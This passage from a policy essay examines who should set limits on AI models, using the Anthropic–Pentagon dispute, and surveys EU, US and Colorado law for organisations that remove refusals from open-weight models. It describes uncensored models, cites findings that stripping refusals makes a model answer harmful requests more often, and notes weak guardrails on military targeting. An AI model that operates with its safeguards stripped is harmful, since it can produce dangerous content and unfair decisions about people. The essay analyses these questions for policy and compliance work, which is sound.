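Amodei made the case for providers in an email of 15 January. He wrote that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. This is a strong argument, though a limited one. A provider has run far more tests on its model than any customer, and has seen it fail in ways that a customer would not think to look for. If the provider warns that the model is unreliable for some use, the customer shouldn't dismiss the warning because that use is legal.

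But Anthropic had two kinds of reason, and they don't have equal weight. Its main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough. That is a factual claim, which Anthropic can support with test results that the Pentagon can check, and a better model might one day make the objection obsolete. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, but the company also told Reuters that it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. A better model would make that objection more pressing, because more effective surveillance is worse for the people under it. A provider has no more expertise on questions of rights than anyone else. It may refuse to sell, as any company may, but it can't claim that its knowledge of the model entitles it to settle such questions.

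Providers are also poorly equipped to enforce their decisions. Under the old arrangement, Anthropic could not detect or stop a breach. OpenAI can do both, if its description is accurate, which gives it something close to the veto Hegseth objected to. The models themselves offer little protection, since Vals AI found few guardrails around military targeting. If a provider discovers a breach, its remedy is to cancel the contract, but that would lose it money, might invite the treatment Anthropic received, and would not help anyone already harmed.

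### Public rules and local knowledge

Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies should not be settling matters of war that are ultimately a state's obligations, whether by recommending targets or by choosing the guardrails. Arguably, the government should not be settling them alone in a private negotiation either. The people whom a weapon might hit or an agency might watch have the most at stake, but they had no part in the emails between Amodei and Michael.

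Public rules would stop the government from avoiding a company's contractual limits by switching suppliers. When Anthropic insisted on two limits, the Pentagon signed with a competitor on the day of the deadline. A law forbidding the same two uses would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and no company would lose business by respecting it. The courts cannot supply such a rule, because both rulings are about whether the government followed procurement and free speech law, and neither decides whether a language model should ever choose a target.

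But hardly any such rules exist. The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law on the subject, leaves out defence. Legislatures are slow, and a statute that named today's models would be out of date before it took effect, so the rule would have to describe how models are used. It would also need inspectors with access to secret work, or it would be no easier to enforce than Anthropic's contract. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans to convene a working group with AI companies and cloud providers. That may be useful, but all of these participants either buy or sell the models.

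Deployers have a more modest claim to decide, based on their knowledge of the work. The CDC is the best example. It has to ask about dangerous diseases to fight epidemics, and a model built for the public can't easily distinguish its scientists from someone who wants to start an epidemic, but the agency could. Once Anthropic understood who was asking and why, it helped make the model usable for the agency's purpose. Similarly, the Swiss court's clerks know why they need an exact translation of a rape victim's testimony and who will check it.

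A deployer can also see misuse sooner than anyone, because it has the logs and the staff. But it gains from loosening the limits and usually isn't the one harmed by a mistake, which weakens its claim to decide. The housing office saves time if its model never refuses, and nobody consults the family that loses a flat. A deployer's knowledge of its own work also doesn't tell it how the model works internally. A caseworker with 20 years' experience would have no way of guessing that removing refusals could make a model more optimistic.

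The Pentagon's position in the military dispute was unusually strong because it was both the deployer and part of the government. It could claim both the authority to decide and the best knowledge of the circumstances. A housing office can claim to know its own files best, but the city council has the authority to decide who gets priority for a flat.

Different parties can make different parts of this decision. The provider should have to disclose where its model is unreliable, with test results as evidence, and may decline a sale. The deployer should decide which legitimate requests the model has to complete. Public rules should set which uses are prohibited for everyone, and someone independent of both the provider and the deployer should be able to read the logs. The Pentagon and Anthropic unsurprisingly failed to settle all of this in one contract clause.

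### Governing the model or governing its use

The dispute reflects a wider disagreement about whether rules on AI should apply to models or to uses. Rules on models require safety training or filters, or restrict who may have a capable model. Rules on uses forbid an act, such as ranking tenants by nationality, whether a person does it with a language model or a spreadsheet.

Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, show why some uses are hard to govern through the model. An analyst writing a report might send a model a photograph and ask whether the vehicle in it is a tank. A weapon's software might send the same photograph and the same question to determine whether to fire. Because the inputs are identical, the model can't refuse the weapon's request without also refusing the analyst's. The weapon is autonomous if it fires on the model's answer without a person's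 approval, and that depends on the software around the model. Surveillance is hard to govern because the harm comes from the number of requests. Looking up one suspect is ordinary police work, and doing the same for 100 million people is mass surveillance, but each request looks the same, so the model can't refuse only the ones that are part of mass surveillance.

Other dangers come from the text itself. A working recipe for a biological weapon does its harm once the wrong person has read it, so a law against using it comes too late. In such cases it makes sense to govern the model, even if that blocks legitimate questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. There are also far fewer providers than users, so a filter at one company covers millions of people, including those who would ignore any rule about use.

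Supporters of governing uses can reply that the filter covers only people who go through that company, and anyone else can download an uncensored model. But rules about use do not help much against someone running such a model at home either, since nobody knows that person is doing it.

Institutions such as courts, welfare offices and hospitals have addresses, budgets and lists of the people their decisions affect, so inspectors can visit them and applicants can complain. Rules about how they use a model are fairer and more practical than rules about the model itself, because any harm they do is likely to come from their decisions, which somebody can check. Armed forces also have addresses and budgets, but they keep much of what they do with a model secret, even from the people it harms. If their suppliers are to have no veto over that use, it has to be open to an inspector or a legislative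 committee that has full clearance and owes no duty to the officials in charge of the programme.

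## What does the law require of an organisation that removes safeguards?

Most AI laws regulate what an organisation does with a model and contain little about refusals. A city that ranks housing applicants with a language model has much the same duties whether or not the model's refusals are intact. But removing them may make the city responsible for the system as if it had built it, and may breach the model's licence.

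The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed rules. It bans a few uses and applies most of its duties to uses it classes as high-risk. Under American law, the duties depend on who the deployer is, what it decides and in which state.

### Ranking, summarising and translating

The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing, asylum and courts. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that assesses social housing applications by eligibility, urgency and priority. The hypothetical housing office does almost exactly this. Its ranking would still be on the list if a caseworker had the final say, because the example covers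 systems that only influence a human decision.

A model that only summarised applications might be exempt. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and the European Commission gives the example of a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The tool is exempt if it only summarises and the case handler has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Translating applications is exempt on similar grounds. So the office could avoid most of the duties by dropping the ranking, but its caseworkers would then have to review the files themselves, which is presumably the work the office wanted the model to save.

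The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, according to *High risk AI systems* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Scoring families by their circumstances is profiling on any ordinary reading. An organisation that relies on the exemption must also document its reasons and register the system. The examples may still change, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

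Courts' use of models is harder to classify. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't bind the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's use of models for its own cases. An EU court that used models in the same way could probably treat translation as preparatory work. Summarising the evidence is less clearly preparatory, because deciding which details of an assault to keep is part of interpreting the facts.

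### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates now in force:

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
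| High-risk uses on the list, such as public benefits, hiring and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row gives public bodies a slightly perverse incentive to install systems before the duties start. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make such systems comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The housing office would have more than two and a half years to comply if it installed an altered model in November 2027, but would have to comply at once if it waited until January 2028.

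An office might also install a standard model in 2027 and remove its refusals in 2028. It is not settled whether that is a significant change of design. The European Union explains in the recitals that any such change makes the full set of duties apply, but it does not mention refusals there.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, check its data for bias, test accuracy and complete a conformity assessment before anyone uses the system. A deployer mostly has to follow the provider's instructions and supervise the results.

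Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose.

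If the housing office buys a finished ranking system and then pays somebody to remove the model's refusals, the change would probably count as substantial, though no regulator or court seems to have decided such a case. Accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and Fafuła's experiment with share predictions suggests that removing refusals can change a model's judgement. The answer would be different if the supplier had planned for a low-refusal version and assessed it from the start. A buyer that expects trouble with refusals should ask for such a version before signing, since that is much cheaper than becoming a provider.

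An office that downloads an open-weight model and builds its own ranking software would be a provider without taking any of these three routes. The Act's general definition covers any organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even if it is also the only user. The office would therefore have a provider's duties from the first day, even if it left all the model's refusals in place. Removing them would add to what it has to test and document. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, confirms that the Act's exemption for open-source systems leaves out high-risk systems, so it would not cover the office's software.

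When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider must normally help the new one. Since the omnibus, this help includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a cautious company has good reason to make that statement.

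Another clause could cause more trouble for users of uncensored models. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and help that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the clause would require the housing office to have a written agreement with whoever supplied its model. Alibaba might sign one for Qwen, but an anonymous Hugging Face account that has uploaded an altered copy almost certainly won't. The omnibus also made breaches of this clause punishable by a fine, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a company. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

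### A third of the original computation

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as Meta and Alibaba. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. Someone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one.

Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 supply a test. A modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Refusal removal comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of the computation for training is:

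C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Retraining the whole model on ten million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 500,000 times fewer than that third.

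A modifier who can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model may use fixed thresholds instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The thresholds are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the compute used for retraining in this example.

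It is less clear that computation settles the matter. The underlying test is whether the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" change significantly, and removing refusals from a very capable model could greatly increase the risk with hardly any computation. In the Swiss study, removing refusals made Llama far more likely to answer harmful requests, although nobody has shown that Llama poses a systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case, with the one-third threshold as a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as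 Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes. For now, an organisation that removes refusals from a model for its own use can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a model provider.

The threshold concerns only the model, so a housing office that stays far below it can still be the provider of a high-risk system.

### Oversight, logs and impact assessments

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Neither article requires evidence that these overseers catch errors, an omission Green criticised in such policies.

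Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions. If the supplier's instructions require a runtime filter, an office that switches it off breaks this rule, even if the change is too small to make the office a provider. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

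A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system from the list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* extends this duty to private organisations that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* includes housing among those services, so a city can't avoid the assessment by handing the flats to a housing association. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The organisation must update it when any of these change. Removing refusals seems to require an update, because the model would then process files it used to refuse.

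The omnibus has reduced the paperwork. The EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, and a deployer may refer to the impact assessment it has already done under data protection law instead of repeating its contents. The requirement to do that data protection assessment has not been postponed, so a housing office that feeds medical letters and police reports to a model on a large scale would almost certainly need one today.

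The omnibus also removed an obstacle to testing for discrimination. Such tests often need data on applicants' ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts its use. The new Article 4a allows deployers as well as providers to use this data for bias tests when no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The office must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody and delete it afterwards. Article 4a doesn't oblige deployers to use the data this way.

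### The ban that mentions refusal training

One part of the Act does treat refusals as a safeguard. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply or put into service an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The European Union lists refusal training, runtime guardrails and filters among the possible safeguards.

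A company that removed the refusals from an image generator and offered it to the public without other protections would risk breaking this ban. A court that runs an altered text model faces much less risk, because the ban concerns images, sound and similar material, and it covers deployers only when they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The recitals state that using a poorly safeguarded system for lawful work is allowed. There is a further exception for authorities with a legal right to handle child abuse material, for instance in criminal proceedings.

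### Armed forces

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. An EU country's army could remove every refusal from a model and have no obligations under the Act. But the exclusion depends on how the system is used, so if the army passed the model to the police to assess suspects, the ordinary rules would apply to the police. The exclusion leaves contracts and national law to govern military models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed the difficulties of relying on them.

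### American federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its closest counterpart is a memorandum, M-25-21, which the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems or bind cities, courts or companies.

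Another federal policy, against "woke AI", doesn't require models to refuse less, although it sounds as if it favours uncensored ones. President Trump's order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Guidance from December 2025 tells them to write these principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as their acceptable-use policies. A supplier couldn't prove neutrality by removing refusals, since Ko's tests on Taiwan found that an altered model can keep its political leaning. "Unbiased" in these documents is mostly about political opinions, so a model could meet the requirements and still rank Hispanic mortgage applicants lower.

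### Discrimination law and New York's audits

Discrimination law applies to a decision whichever tool produced it, so a landlord can't defend a biased ranking of applicants by blaming the model. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability, national origin and family status, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does much the same for jobs. An EU directive from 2000 covers racial discrimination in housing.

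These laws cover unequal results as well as open prejudice. In the housing office example, applicants who needed an interpreter were ranked high less often than others. In the United States, such an applicant could argue that the ranking has a disparate impact by national origin. The applicant would have to show that the model, or some other specific policy, caused the gap, and the office could answer that the policy serves a valid purpose. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That makes a government lawsuit less likely, but the order did not repeal the statutes, and people can still sue.

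New York City went further and required employers to check for gaps between groups in advance. Since July 2023, a company that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city has needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The company must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

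Compliance seems to have been poor. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Enforcement has been weak too. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17. A rule that lets companies decide whether it covers them will probably miss many that it should cover.

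### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists housing and essential government services among the areas covered.

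Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to assess a system's impact and take care to prevent discrimination. Legislators dropped the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The state's attorney general has until the day the new law takes effect to adopt rules on what deployers must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, which could leave deployers very little time to prepare.

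The change matters for uncensored models because the person affected cannot see most of what can go wrong with them. A rejected applicant will get a notice and can ask for a person to review the decision, but she can see only her own case. The repealed law would have required the deployer to look for a pattern across all its cases before anyone complained. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply, but they are of little use until someone suspects discrimination.

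### Laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two start in January 2027. They require safety frameworks and incident reports, mainly from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, a model counts as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.3 70B took about one-sixteenth of that.

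A small deployer of an altered open-weight model is therefore almost certainly outside these laws. California may be an exception, because it counts the computation used in the original training together with that used in any later modification. Somebody who altered an open-weight model above the threshold might count as its developer and owe some lighter duties, such as publishing a report about it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

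The laws bind the company that trains refusals into a model, but not the hobbyist who removes those refusals or the housing office that downloads the result. This is an obvious gap for people worried about uncensored models.

### Who is liable for an altered model

When an altered model causes harm, the injured person could in principle sue the original developer, whoever removed the refusals, or the deployer. In practice, they will often sue the deployer, because it made the decision, can be located, and may be the only one of the three with a contract or a legal duty towards them. Removing a safeguard also gives the original developer a good defence, since the harmful model was not the one it released.

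New EU rules on defective products follow this logic. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service is liable as if they had manufactured it. Hobbyists who share free software outside any business are exempt. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would help a patient harmed by a bad medical summary. A family that lost a flat would instead have to rely on discrimination law or an appeal against the city's decision. The Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over AI under ordinary negligence rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

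American courts are still working out how far suppliers are liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. She accepted that a supplier could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had handed screening over to it. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

Licences mostly leave the risk with the deployer. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone alter the model but offers no warranty. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 is stricter. Its acceptable-use policy forbids intentionally removing safety measures and unlawfully discriminating in housing, jobs and credit. A user must also compensate Meta if a third party sues it over the user's conduct. An office that removes Llama's refusals may therefore lose its right to use the model. Downloading a copy that a stranger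 has altered doesn't solve this, since the stranger can't grant rights that Meta withheld. Qwen3 would be the safer choice legally, and it refused none of the passages in the Swiss study.

### NIST's framework

The best-known voluntary standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. Its four functions are to assign responsibility (govern), work out what the system is for and whom it affects (map), test it (measure), and act on the results (manage). In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with suggested actions for 12 risks, including harmful bias and over-reliance on a system's output.

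The framework suits uncensored models quite well, because it starts from how a model is used and does not assume that the model refuses any requests. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum level of performance. An office could follow every step, find that its caseworkers miss most planted errors, record this and carry on. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, at least lets an outside auditor certify that an organisation manages AI in an orderly way, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular ranking is fair.

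Neither standard replaces the law. In the EU, a provider that follows official harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Following NIST's framework does not create that presumption. Delays in writing the harmonised standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

### The housing office's list

If the office is in an EU city and builds its ranking from an altered open-weight model, it will be both provider and deployer. The table lists what it would need once the high-risk duties apply, and some measures that no EU law specifically requires.

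| What the office needs | EU law that requires it |
|---|---|
| Risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment | AI Act, as provider |
| Written agreement with the model's supplier | AI Act, as provider |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Act, as deployer |
| Data protection impact assessment | Data protection law, already in force |
| Tests of accuracy, and checks of the data for bias | AI Act, as provider |
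| The same files run through the original and the altered model | None |
| A count of the lawful files the model refuses or softens | None |
| Planted errors, to measure how many the caseworkers catch | None |
| Logs for at least six months | AI Act |
| Notice to applicants that a model helps to decide | AI Act, as deployer |
| Notice that the model's refusals have been removed | None |
| Explanation of the model's part in a decision, on request | AI Act, as deployer |
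| A person to hear an objection to a fully automated decision | Data protection law, already in force |
| A copy of the model's summary for every applicant, unasked | None |

In Colorado, the notice, the records and the human review would remain, but the state's AI law would not require the impact assessment.

The right to a human hearing may apply more widely than the table shows. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a housing list where nobody reads the bottom 850 names.

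Comparing the two models and planting errors are the most useful of the optional tests, because they can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. The office could do both with files it already has.

The optional summary would make the appeal route work better. Applicants can already request their personal data, but a family that doesn't know a summary exists has no reason to ask. A woman who read a softened account of her husband's violence would spot the error. The office would have to show her the summary in person or through a secure account, because her husband might open a letter sent to her home.
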